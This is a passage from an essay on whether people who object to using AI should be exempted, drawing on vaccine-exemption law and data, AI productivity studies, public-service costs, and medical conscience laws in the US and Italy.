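- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's fundamental rights.

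An employee who refuses AI for Nicholson's reasons should meet these conditions if she frames the belief carefully. "This chatbot uses too much electricity" is an opinion that a more efficient model could change. "I must not add needlessly to the damage we are doing to the climate" is much closer to Nicholson's belief. A forecast that AI will put illustrators out of work is also an opinion, but a conviction that people have a right to live by their own skill might qualify, particularly if it shapes how the employee lives. An employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism in 2020. A year earlier, another had rejected a waiter's vegetarianism, partly because vegetarians have many different reasons for not eating meat. Opponents of AI have at least as many reasons for their position, which could count against them in the same way.

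A qualifying belief has less protection in Britain, where employers have no general duty to accommodate it as they do under Title VII. An employee would have to argue that a rule requiring everyone to use a chatbot is indirect discrimination, and the employer could defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds governments in most of Europe, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A government may never interfere with what a person believes, but it may limit how she acts on the belief if the limit is set out in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as protecting public health or the rights of others. In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 9 covered a Jehovah's Witness who refused military service. In *Vavřička and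 Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), it decided that Article 9 did not cover Pavel Vavřička, a father whom the Czech authorities fined for not having his children vaccinated, because his critical opinion of vaccination was not cogent and serious enough to be a protected belief.

Article 9 can protect a secular objection to AI, but the objection has to be more than scepticism about a technology. The objector must also show that refusing AI is closely connected to the belief. In *Arrowsmith v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that pacifism was a belief, but not that giving soldiers leaflets against service in Northern Ireland was a way of practising it. A government office could similarly argue that refusing to use its chatbot is only loosely connected to a belief in protecting the climate.

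### Easy and hard exemptions

Each American state sets its own rules for school vaccination, which makes the states useful to compare. Most require vaccines for school entry but let parents decline for religious reasons, and some also accept personal beliefs. Some states require only a signed form, while others require a letter, notarisation or yearly renewal.

Saad Omer and colleagues used these differences in a 2006 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They grouped states by the reasons they accepted and how easily they granted exemptions, and followed exemption rates from 1991 to 2004. In states where exemptions were easy to get, the average rate doubled, from 1.26% to 2.51%. The rate did not increase significantly in states with harder procedures or in states that accepted only religious reasons. After adjusting for differences in population, they found that states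 with easy exemptions had about 50% more cases of whooping cough among people aged 18 and under. The study was observational, and voters in states with easy exemptions may already have been warier of vaccines.

Changes within one state are better evidence. From 2011, Washington State required parents who wanted an exemption to get a health professional's signature confirming that they had discussed the benefits and risks of vaccination. Omer and colleagues estimated that this cut the exemption rate by about 40%, or 2.9 percentage points. The professional did not have to approve the parents' reasons or judge whether they were sincere. Much of the decline probably came from parents who had claimed exemptions because it was quicker than finding vaccination records or making an appointment, though other parents may have changed their minds after the discussion.

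California ended non-medical exemptions from the 2016–17 school year. The share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6% in a year. Over the following two years the share with medical exemptions more than tripled, from 0.2% to 0.7%, and in 2019 legislators passed another law to check doctors' decisions. Some parents who could no longer get a non-medical exemption had evidently found a doctor willing to grant a medical one. An institution that ends religious exemptions from AI might similarly receive more requests on grounds of anxiety or eye strain.

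Exemptions have become much more common since these studies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) gives a national rate of 4.2% for the 2025–26 school year, up from 3.6% a year earlier. That is about 155,000 children, and the rate exceeds 5% in 24 states. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) attributes the growth entirely to non-medical exemptions, which rose from 1.9% of kindergartners in 2020–21 to 4.0%.

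Measles vaccination rates among kindergartners range from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia (Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026*, 2026). Idaho grants exemptions on a parent's signed statement, while West Virginia's vaccination law contains no religious exemption. But only 17% of Idaho's kindergartners have a non-medical exemption, so exemptions cannot account for the whole gap. Procedure also doesn't fully explain the rise in exemptions since 2020. Most states did not make exemptions easier to get in those years, so more parents must have wanted them, presumably because the pandemic made many people distrust vaccines. Requests to avoid AI could increase in the same way if public opinion turned against it, whatever procedure employers required.

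Australia's experience shows a weakness in exemptions that depend on membership of a religion. Parents there had to keep their children's vaccinations up to date to receive certain family payments, unless they had an accepted reason for refusing. Opponents of vaccination promoted a body called the Church of Conscious Living to parents as a way to claim a religious exemption. The federal government withdrew the only religious exemption it had approved, for Christian Scientists, and since January 2016 it has accepted only medical reasons. Officials can easily apply a membership rule, but it exempts people who join a church just to qualify and excludes people who object out of personal conviction. It would have excluded Erin Maus, whose denomination had no position on AI.

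### The Amish schools in New York

New York applied a sincerity test from 1966, excusing children from vaccination if their parents held "genuine and sincere religious beliefs" against it. The Second Circuit's *Miller v. McDonald* (2026) recounts how the legislature repealed this exemption in June 2019, while keeping the medical one, after the measles outbreak of 2018–19, the worst in the United States for over 25 years. The share of pupils with religious exemptions in private and religious schools had risen from 0.54% to 1.53%, but in six schools in Rockland County, where the outbreak was centred, up to 20% had exemptions. Health officials traced 44 cases to one child with a religious exemption.

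Many Amish object to vaccines because they believe God calls them to live self-reliantly and apart from the modern world, and because they associate vaccine development with abortion. In late 2021 the state audited three Amish schools and found that they had admitted unvaccinated pupils. The state fined them a total of $118,000, assuming that most of the children had attended illegally for only one day. The families would not teach their children at home because they regard learning in a group as vital to a child's spiritual development. The schools sued in 2023, along with two parents, Joseph Miller and Jonas Smucker, and a representative of all the Amish schools in the state.

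The plaintiffs in *Miller v. McDonald* lost in the trial court and on appeal. On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the appeal ruling and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*, its decision on storybook opt-outs, without giving any other reasons (SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*). According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions.

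On 30 June 2026 the Second Circuit ruled against the Amish again. They had argued that the state could not excuse children from vaccination for medical reasons while refusing to excuse them for religious ones. The judges answered that New York wanted to protect children's health, and that a medical exemption does so by sparing a child a vaccine that would hurt her, while a religious exemption only increases the risk of disease. Officials also could not grant medical exemptions at their discretion, because the regulations define which conditions count. Since the law was neutral and applied generally, the state only had to show a rational basis for it, and the Amish conceded that there was one.

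*Mahmoud* did not help the Amish either. Under that ruling, a burden on parents must be of the same character as the one in *Yoder*, where compulsory schooling threatened to draw Amish teenagers away from their faith. The Amish argued that vaccination is worse than an unwanted story, because parents can counter a story at home but cannot undo an injection. The judges replied that how serious a burden is does not determine its character. The vaccination law neither affects what schools teach nor requires a child to affirm anything.

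Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the challengers had gone back to the Supreme Court by October. Since the Second Circuit's June ruling, the Court has also denied two similar requests. On 8 September it refused to let a Catholic mother send her son to a New York kindergarten without the required vaccines (Mark, 2026, *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y.*). NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that on 3 December it refused James Childs, a father in Maine whose son could not start eighth grade. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted both requests. These emergency orders do not settle the constitutional question, but they suggest that most of the justices are not eager to require religious exemptions from vaccination.

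The Second Circuit's reasoning is less discouraging for people who object to AI than the result suggests. In the earlier example, a state agency saves staff time by having an AI agent interview applicants, but gives deaf applicants a caseworker. The agency can define deafness as precisely as New York defines a medical reason. But a caseworker's hour costs the same whether the applicant is deaf or follows the Gur rule against talking to AI, so both exceptions undermine the goal of saving staff time equally. On the Second Circuit's test, the two look comparable, and the agency would need a compelling reason to refuse the Gur follower. The agency could reply that religious requests might be far more numerous, which would matter because the judges compared the total risk from each exemption, not the risk from one child. Another court might also follow the appeals court in the Colorado preschool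 case, which took a narrower view of what makes a secular exception comparable.

Parents who object to an AI tutor also have a stronger case than the Amish who objected to vaccination, because the Second Circuit distinguished vaccination from schooling, and tutoring is part of schooling.

### Infection and cost

The comparison with vaccination fails when it comes to harm to other people. An unvaccinated child can give measles to a baby too young for the vaccine or to a classmate with leukaemia. A man who refuses a chatbot and waits for a caseworker mainly adds to the agency's costs and perhaps lengthens the queue.

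Infection also has a threshold. Public health officials want at least 95% of a community vaccinated against measles, because below that level the virus can spread from one unprotected person to the next. A few refusals may do almost no harm, but the danger rises suddenly when there are too many in one place. The United States had 285 confirmed cases of measles in 2024 and 2,777 by August 2026. The burden of refusing AI usually grows more gradually. If a benefits office interviews fifty objectors in person instead of five, it needs roughly ten times as many hours, but the fiftieth interview adds no more work than the fifth.

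Evidence that easy exemptions increase refusals therefore has different implications for AI. In Washington State, every parent who signed the exemption form out of convenience left a child less protected. If a benefits office makes it easy to ask for a person and some applicants do so because chatbots irritate them, the office spends more and those applicants are happier with the service. A government can fairly be much stricter about vaccine exemptions than about requests to deal with a person.

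Refusing AI can endanger other people. A radiographer who will not look at an AI system's warnings may miss a tumour the system found, and a parent who refuses AI on a child's behalf puts the child at risk. The vaccination laws are a closer model for these cases, as is the Second Circuit's willingness to let a state refuse all religious exemptions. The number of objectors would still matter, since another radiographer could check the scans if only one refused.

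### Whether to test sincerity

Supporters of sincerity tests can fairly argue that without one, anyone who wants to avoid a tiresome duty can use a right meant for conscientious objectors. The British figures for 1907–09 show how many more people may object when the test is removed. An employer with a limited number of jobs that do not involve AI might want to keep them for people who would otherwise have to resign.

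But a test can exclude people for the wrong reasons. Magistrates in Lambeth refused Edmund Green, and those in Banbury would have refused all mothers. An official who thinks an objection to AI is silly will be tempted to conclude that the objector is insincere, just as magistrates who favoured vaccination found it hard to believe that parents who opposed it were sincere. New York's test also did not prevent exemptions from clustering, since an entire community can sincerely share a belief.

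Past conduct is more reliable evidence of sincerity than an interview. Frances Quaring, who refused a photograph on her driving licence, kept no pictures in her home, and David Durman already switched off AI features wherever he could. An employer can ask about such conduct without debating whether the belief is true, but it should not expect perfect consistency. Plenty of sincere people have used a chatbot before deciding that doing so was wrong, and the Supreme Court accepted Eddie Thomas's refusal to make tank turrets although he was willing to make steel for them.

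The evidence from Washington State suggests a better alternative. The state reduced exemptions by asking parents to take an extra step, without examining anyone's conscience. A government office could ask people who want a caseworker to request one by post or telephone, or to accept a slightly later appointment. People with a mild preference would mostly use the chatbot, while someone who believes that talking to it is a sin would take the extra step. But extra steps are hardest for people with little time or money, and a claimant waiting for money to pay her rent may use the chatbot despite a strong conviction. The step should therefore be small and should not delay an urgent payment.

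Where providing a person on request adds only a modest cost, an office need not ask about beliefs, as the second camp proposes. Employers cannot always do this, because an employee who avoids AI may leave part of her job to her colleagues. The British declaration of 1907 would suit many workplaces. The employee would state in writing what she refuses and that her conscience forbids it, and her manager would accept this unless he had specific evidence that it was false. The EEOC already recommends a similar approach, and the employer could still argue about hardship, for which he has better evidence than he has about her beliefs.

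## What it costs to provide a way without AI

Under *Groff*, an employer who refuses an exemption has to show that granting it would impose a substantial cost on that particular business. A benefits office also has to consider the cost before it promises everyone a caseworker, as does a school before it excuses a child from an AI tutor. All three can estimate the cost from a few figures.

### One worker

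For a single employee, the yearly cost is roughly:

*cost = pay × share of output lost + cost of reassigning tasks*

Her pay serves as an estimate of the value of her work. The estimate is probably a little low, because employers usually expect a worker to bring in more than they pay her.

Suppose the marketing writer earns $100,000 a year and produces 20% less copy than she would with a chatbot. Her employer loses $20,000 worth of work a year. If a colleague also spends 50 hours, at $50 an hour, on tasks that nobody can do without the chatbot, the total is $22,500. For a company with two hundred such writers, that is about a tenth of one per cent of its $20 million payroll. For an agency with three writers, it is 7.5%. A judge could easily expect the company to bear this cost and allow the agency to refuse the exemption.

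Evan Peña, the employment lawyer, gave HR Dive a much harder hypothetical, in which one customer service worker uses AI and completes 40 tickets a day while another, who has a religious exemption, completes three. If the second worker earns $40,000 a year (another illustrative figure), the lost output is 37 tickets in 40, or 92.5%, and the cost is $37,000 a year.

A large company could afford $37,000 as well, so the formula alone does not explain why she would probably lose. Her problem is how little of the job she does. The company would need more than 13 people like her to match one colleague, and Peña said such a gap could raise the question of whether she is completing the job's essential functions. An exemption changes how someone does a job, but it does not oblige an employer to keep paying a person who leaves nearly all of it undone.

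Three tickets a day is very low, though. If staff completed 20 a day before the company bought the AI, someone working by hand should still manage about 20, so she would lose half her output instead of nearly all of it. Ticket counts can also mislead if the AI handles the simple ones. The employer could give her the difficult tickets that the AI passes to a person, and three of those might be a reasonable day's work.

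### Whether refusers fall behind

Both examples assume that people who refuse AI produce less. If AI would make a worker *g* times as productive, refusing it reduces her potential output by a fraction 1 − 1/*g*. The marketing writer's 20% loss therefore assumes that the chatbot would make her 25% more productive. If it would double her output, the loss would be 50%.

Software is the best place to test the assumption, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January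 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target, with the average developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. But when He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they could attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to the developer's own use. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and occurred among all developers at once, including those with no recorded AI use, so a developer there who refused to use AI might have shared in some of it.

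The gain also depended heavily on how much each person used the tools. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may simply use AI more, so heavy use may not cause the whole difference. An objector whose manager forces her to use AI will probably be a light user, in which case the employer loses very little output by exempting her. It loses much more if its realistic alternative is to replace her with an enthusiastic user.

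A rise in pull requests also need not bring an equal rise in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased their commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, meaning versions published for people to use, rose by 30%. The paper attributes the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and launching the product.

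The table applies the formula to each result for an illustrative $100,000 post, before any cost of reassigning tasks.

| Measure | AI users' output relative to working without AI | Share a refuser loses | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, on first using AI (He and colleagues) | 1.12 times | 11% | $11,000 |
| Pull requests, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.46 times | 32% | $32,000 |
| Pull requests, whole increase at the company | 2.09 times | 52% | $52,000 |
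| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.8 times | 64% | $64,000 |
| Projects | 1.5 times | 33% | $33,000 |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% | $23,000 |

For the same engineer working without AI, an employer who counts commits would calculate a loss nearly three times as large as one who counts releases. Releases seem the fairer measure, because customers buy software, not commits. Even releases may overstate the loss, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they checked, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

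The employer also saves what it would have spent on the objector's AI tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding tool reached $856 per developer per month by April 2026, or over $10,000 a year. That reduces the $32,000 in the table to about $22,000. The company did not limit developers' spending, so other employers would probably save less.

An objector who will still read AI-written code may even be useful. People willing to read code carefully had become scarce at the company. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. An engineer whose exemption, like David Durman's, covers only their own use of AI could spend more time reviewing. An engineer who also objects to working with AI's output would have had little left to do there, because AI had a part in about 90% of pull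 requests by the end.

According to Futurism, Erin Maus found that she completed her coding tasks as quickly as a colleague who used AI. This is her own account of one comparison, and she has an interest in the result, but it fits the finding that many users gain little. Results also differ by setting. AI raised output by 44% on code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% on older code, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An earlier randomised trial, which He and colleagues cite, found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, but it tested tools from early 2025, and much better ones have appeared since.

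The evidence therefore does not justify assuming that refusing AI halves a worker's output or leaves it unchanged. For software engineers at companies that use AI heavily, a loss of between a fifth and a third seems a reasonable estimate. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their figures may not apply to other work. A grant editor like Durman probably loses less output by refusing.

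### A million contacts with a public office

For a public service, the extra cost of letting people refuse has two parts:

*extra cost = number who refuse × (cost of a human contact − cost of an automated contact) + cost of staff who are waiting for someone to call*

Current figures for the first part are rough. AAP's *Hold the phone calls digital services may save time* quotes a spokesman for a study of Australian government services, who put the cost of a contact at about A$2 online, A$15 by telephone and A$100 in person. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), spent £881 million on customer service in 2022–23 and received 38 million calls and 22 million items of post, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). That is about £15 per call or item of post, but the figure is crude because many callers never reached an adviser and some letters take far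 longer than others to answer. The auditors told HMRC to develop accurate data to compare the costs of different channels.

The cost of an automated contact is even harder to estimate. The US Treasury's inspector general found the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) data on its chat service for people who owe tax too unreliable to judge whether the service was efficient (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). One report showed a member of staff conducting 603 chats at once on a system that allows three. AI also has fixed costs that are not included in the price of a chat. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in March 2026 that two IRS units had spent over $58 million on AI of all kinds in fiscal year 2024.

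With those warnings in mind, suppose an office handles a million contacts a year through an AI agent, and 5% of the people who contact it ask for a person instead. Staff would have to take 50,000 calls. At the Australian rates, each call costs A$13 more than an automated contact, so the formula gives an extra cost of A$650,000 a year, or 65 cents for each of the million contacts.

The second part of the formula covers idle time. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, found that telephone staff spent as much as 34% of the tax-filing season waiting for the phone to ring (IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026)). In 2023 that came to nearly 1.3 million hours. Staff could have closed more than 1.5 million other cases in that time. The IRS could not easily switch people between answering calls and dealing with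 post.

In the illustration, 50,000 calls at the British average of about 14 minutes take around 11,500 hours. If each employee works 1,500 hours a year and spends a third of them waiting for calls, the office needs about 12 people. The A$15 rate would roughly cover their cost, including waiting time, so a service of this size has little extra standby cost.

The cost per call can be much higher in a small office. Suppose an office handles 10,000 contacts a year and 5% ask for a person. That is 500 calls, or about two every working day, and at A$13 each they would add only A$6,500. But someone has to be available to answer the phone, and two others have to cover illness and leave. If the office employed three people for this purpose alone, at the same cost per person, it would spend about A$190,000 a year, or nearly A$400 per call, almost all of it on standby time.

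The office could avoid most of this by not promising an immediate answer. An objector could leave a number, and a caseworker could call back between other tasks. Those 500 calls would then take about 115 hours of staff time a year. Callbacks should suit most conscientious objectors, unless an urgent payment depends on the call.

Most large agencies already pay for standby staff. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, automation handled 1.6 million of the roughly 5.1 million calls to the US Social Security Administration's main number in September 2025. That left about 3.5 million. A few months earlier, the agency had moved at least 1,000 employees to its phone lines despite its new AI assistant (Government Executive's *SSA touts service improvements, but reassignments tell a different story* (2025)). HMRC estimated that as many as 20% of its customers, about seven million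 people, could need help to use its digital services. An agency that keeps staff for these people can also serve a few thousand conscientious objectors for only the cost of handling their calls. The full cost of standby staff is attributable to objectors only if the agency would otherwise close its phone line completely.

Agencies also tend to save less from automation than they plan, which makes refusals cheaper than the difference between A$15 and A$2 suggests. Use of HMRC's online accounts and app more than tripled between 2016–17 and 2022–23, but staff numbers in personal tax, its largest customer service directorate, fell by only 4% between 2019–20 and 2023–24. Advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than three years earlier, but each call took 21% longer. The National Audit Office thought one reason might be that people now settled simple questions online. HMRC estimated that 72%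 of its calls in 2023–24 resulted from its own failures and delays, customers' mistakes, or people chasing progress. Fixing some of those problems would free far more staff time than a few objectors would use.

Human staff do not always give better answers than AI. When the auditor general called Canada's tax agency in 2025 with general questions about individual taxes, staff answered accurately 17% of the time, according to Global News' *CRA gave accurate tax info to 17% of individual callers* (2025). The agency's C$18 million chatbot answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five correctly (iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025)). Six questions are too few to show which channel is most accurate. But an office that counts only the cost of each contact will miss the cost of repeat calls from people who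 got a wrong answer.

### Denmark's Digital Post

The 5% in the illustration is close to the share of people exempt from Digital Post, the digital mailbox in which Denmark requires residents aged 15 and over to receive letters from public authorities. Digital Post is not an AI system, but it shows how many people a government serves by other means when it makes a digital service compulsory. In the first quarter of 2026, 4,860,331 people were registered and 238,479 were exempt, or 4.7% of the combined total, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*.

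The exempt share was once much higher. The Copenhagen Post's *Quarter of a million people ignoring their digital post* (2015) reported about 4.2 million people enrolled and half a million exempt, or more than 10%. The share probably fell in large part because older people who had never used a computer died and younger people took their place.

People can apply for these exemptions because they are unable to receive Digital Post, not because they object to it on principle. The authorities then send them ordinary letters (Ringkøbing-Skjern Municipality's *Digital services*). The share of people who would refuse AI on principle could be much smaller than 5%, but an opt-out that anyone can use without giving a reason might attract more. American tax returns are a closer model for this, since most people may file on paper without explaining why. About 6% of individual returns in 2025, or 11 million,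 were filed on paper. Paper filers whose refunds were late waited 14 weeks on average, compared with seven for those who filed electronically, so some people evidently accept a slower service to get the one they want.

Danish authorities sent about 254 million digital messages in 2025, or roughly 50 for each registered person, though some presumably went to businesses. If each person exempt from digital mail received 50 letters instead, the authorities would post about 12 million letters a year. At an illustrative 20 kroner per letter for printing and postage, that would cost about 240 million kroner, or 1,000 kroner (around $150) per exempt person.

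Like standby staff, the postal network is a separate cost. The number of letters in Denmark has fallen by about 90% since 2000. According to the Universal Postal Union's *Denmark's postal reform*, the state paid the postal company PostNord an estimated 150 million kroner in 2023 to cover the net cost of its duty to serve the whole country. The government has since abolished that duty and now relies on licensed companies to deliver nationwide at uniform prices (Copenhagen Economics, *Two years without the postal USO in Denmark*, 2026). Exempt people still need their letters delivered, so the state could not drop this cost altogether when most Danes went digital.

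### Teacher time

In schools, the main cost is the time a teacher spends preparing other work for a child who opts out. As an illustration, suppose an English teacher sets a chatbot exercise 18 times a year and one pupil's parents object. If she spends half an hour writing each alternative and ten minutes marking it separately, the objection adds 12 hours to her work each year, or $600 at an assumed $50 an hour.

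A second objector in the same class adds only three hours of marking, because the teacher has already written the alternative. If four teachers share the exercises, each spends a little over two hours a year preparing them instead of nine. A teacher who still has the exercise she set before the school bought the chatbot may have nothing to prepare. The lecturer also spends almost no extra time on the history student who searches the library catalogue instead of using a chatbot.

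Providing an alternative costs more when an AI tutor has replaced teaching. If an objecting family wants a weekly 45-minute session with a teacher restored, the school must provide 27 hours of teaching a year, which costs $1,350. Six objecting children could share that session at the same total cost, so the cost per child is lower when objectors attend the same school. Limits on the tool's use also reduce the cost of an alternative. A New York high-school student who refused the mathematics coach in the city's pilot would need only 20 minutes of other work a week.

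The cost is highest where a district uses the AI tutor in several subjects every day. Replacing 45 minutes of daily tutoring with a teacher over 180 school days takes 135 hours, or 13.5% of the year for a teacher who spends 1,000 hours in class. That is hard to justify for one child, but a school could spend almost nothing by seating her with a textbook in a lesson that a teacher is already giving to another class. She would get less attention than in the session her parents wanted.

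## Who bears the cost of refusal: evidence from medical conscience laws

The English teacher who writes separate exercises for one pupil gives up 12 hours a year because of a belief she may not share. Extra work like hers, done by someone who did not ask for the exemption, is a third-party burden. Medicine offers some of the best evidence on such burdens. Many countries have for decades let doctors and nurses refuse to take part in abortions, and Italy publishes detailed figures on the results.

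### The conditions attached to a right to refuse

The US Congress passed the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church, in 1973, soon after *Roe v. Wade* established a constitutional right to abortion. The amendments bar hospitals that receive certain federal funds from dismissing staff who refuse on religious or moral grounds to assist with an abortion or a sterilisation. They also protect staff who do assist. The later Coats-Snowe Amendment gives related protection, as Harris (2024) explains in a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight.

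The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which handles complaints under federal conscience laws, issued a broad rule in 2019 that three federal district courts held unlawful. *Safeguarding the Rights of Conscience as Protected by Federal Statutes* (2024) withdrew part of that rule and kept a 2011 framework under which HHS considers disputes case by case. HHS also encourages hospitals to post a notice telling staff about their rights, according to a department fact sheet.

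HHS believes that Congress meant to balance conscience against patients' access to care. *HHS Issues Final Rule on Conscience Rights in Healthcare*, a critical commentary from the Federalist Society, argues that the conscience protections are absolute. The wording of the Church Amendments gives this view some support, because it includes no undue hardship defence and no duty to give early notice or refer the patient to someone else. A law for AI objectors on the same model, like the one Whittney Barth has considered, would therefore protect them much more strongly than Title VII does.

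One provision of the amendments goes beyond abortion and sterilisation and lets people refuse to assist in any part of an HHS-funded health programme if doing so would violate their religious beliefs or moral convictions. A nurse could try to cite it if she refused to use an AI tool. But courts have generally held that individuals cannot sue under the amendments, so she would depend on HHS to take up her complaint.

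Italy attached more duties to refusal. Law 194 of 1978 legalised abortion, and its Article 9 lets health workers refuse to take part. They must declare their objection within a month of starting work at a hospital that provides abortions. They cannot refuse if the woman's life is in danger, and must care for her before and after the procedure. Hospitals must still provide the abortion, and regional governments must ensure that they do, moving staff between hospitals if necessary. Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini point out in *The Impact of Gynecologists' Conscientious Objection on Access to Abortion in Italy* (2018) that objectors do not have to refer a woman to a willing doctor. By contrast, in a 2014 case about two Scottish midwives, the UK Supreme Court described a duty to refer as a usual feature of conscience clauses in health care.

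Hospitals could apply these conditions to AI without much difficulty. Suppose a ward uses software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, and one nurse believes she must not let a machine direct the care she gives. She would tell her manager before he drew up the rota, so he could pair her with a colleague who reads the warnings. If a patient asked what the software had found, she would fetch that colleague. If she were alone on the ward when the alarm sounded, she would have to respond to it.

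### Savulescu and Wicclair

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in the *BMJ* in 2006 that doctors' personal values should have little influence on the care they give. He was concerned partly about fairness between patients, because a woman whose doctor refuses has to find another, which is easier if she understands the health system. He also thought that accepting sincerity as a justification would excuse too much. Nobody would let an intensive-care doctor turn away patients over 70 because he sincerely believed they had already had a fair share of life. Savulescu thought doctors who disagree with the law could campaign to change it, but should meanwhile give patients the care it allows. In a 2017 article, he and Udo Schuklenk proposed selecting people without such objections for the relevant specialties.

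Mark Wicclair, an American philosopher, defended a limited right to refuse in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011). He rejected both the view that refusing is incompatible with being a doctor and the view that a doctor's conscience always comes first. A doctor who acts against her deepest moral convictions may lose her integrity and self-respect, which Wicclair counted as a serious harm. But she also has obligations to her patients. He would not protect a refusal that discriminates against patients, prevents them from getting information or timely care, or puts an excessive burden on colleagues.

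Savulescu's argument is weaker when the objection is to AI. A gynaecologist who objects to abortion withholds the treatment, whereas a dermatologist who refuses diagnostic software can still examine the mole. The patient loses only what the software would have added. If the software finds melanomas that the dermatologist misses, though, she could die, and Wicclair's limits would rule out the refusal as firmly as Savulescu's argument would. The two philosophers disagree mainly about refusals that do patients little harm. Such refusals are easy to find while objectors are few, but can become rarer when most practitioners object, as Italian gynaecologists do to abortion.

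### When most doctors refuse

In 2023, 57.1% of Italian gynaecologists were objectors, down from 71% in 2016. The 2023 figure comes from the health ministry's annual report to Parliament, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge concernente norme per la tutela* (2026). The shares were lower among anaesthetists (35.1%) and non-medical staff (30.9%). The table combines the ministry's data with regional shares from *Numeri stabili ma trend in movimento* (2026), an article from AOGOI, Italy's association of hospital gynaecologists.

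| Area | Gynaecologists who object | Hospitals and clinics with a maternity or gynaecology ward that perform abortions | Weekly abortions per willing gynaecologist | Residents' abortions that take place in another region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molise | 91.7% | 33.3% | 5.9 | 25.6% |
| Sicily | 78.6% | 46.3% | 1.5 | 5.4% |
| Abruzzo | 75.0% | 50.0% | 1.3 | 10.7% |
| Bolzano (province) | 73.7% | 28.6% | 1.2 | 3.4% |
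| Puglia | 73.0% | 66.7% | 1.5 | 4.9% |
| Campania | 71.4% | 27.3% | 1.7 | 6.3% |
| Italy | 57.1% | 61.1% | 0.8 | 5.4% |

Molise, a small region in the south, is the extreme case. Its figures are consistent with 11 of its 12 gynaecologists objecting, which would mean that one doctor performed all 260 abortions there in 2023. A quarter of Molise residents who had an abortion went to another region for it.

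The pattern is less clear in the other areas in the table. Women in Sicily and Puglia left their region about as often as women in Italy as a whole. More women travelled within their region in Abruzzo and Campania, where 23.4% and 22.3% went to another province, compared with 12.0% nationally. People also travel for other reasons. Basilicata, next to Puglia, has the highest share of women who leave, at 38.0%, although its willing gynaecologists perform fewer than one abortion a week each. Most women from its province of Matera go outside the region, mainly to the neighbouring provinces of Bari and Taranto, where the hospital may be closer.

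The health ministry denies that objectors are the problem. Between 2014 and 2023 the number of willing gynaecologists rose from 1,408 to 1,900, while abortions fell by almost a third. In 2023, 80.4% of women had the procedure within 14 days of getting the required certificate, up from 59.6% in 2011. The ministry suggests that any remaining difficulties come from how regions organise their services.

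Italy's National Bioethics Committee had already made a similar argument. *The no correlation argument* (2017) describes how the committee compared 2006 with 2009 and found that the shares of objectors and of women treated within 14 days had both risen slightly. But two years are too few to show that objectors have no effect, and regions moved in different directions. National trends also have several causes. The ministry attributes the shorter waits mainly to the growing use of abortion pills, which could hide delays that objectors cause.

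Autorino and colleagues tested the connection more carefully by following Italy's regions from 2002 to 2016 and adjusting for differences such as income, religious attendance and the share of foreign women. When the share of objecting gynaecologists in a region rose by ten percentage points, the net outflow of women seeking abortions, as a percentage of abortions performed in the region, rose by about two points. Because some people travel to hospitals with better reputations for any kind of care, they also allowed for women who left the region to give birth, which reduced the effect to 1.5 points. The share of women who waited more than four weeks for an abortion rose by 0.6 points.

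Autorino and colleagues then examined about a million individual records. Women from regions with more objectors were more likely to have an abortion elsewhere, even when the analysis excluded those who had only crossed into a neighbouring province. Women with a university education travelled most. Foreign women travelled less than Italian women, although the share of objectors affected foreign women somewhat more.

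These studies are observational and the effects are modest, but they make it hard to claim that widespread objection does no harm. The records also omit women who never reached a hospital. Officials estimated that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 illegal abortions in 2016, and nobody knows how many of the women involved had first met an objector.

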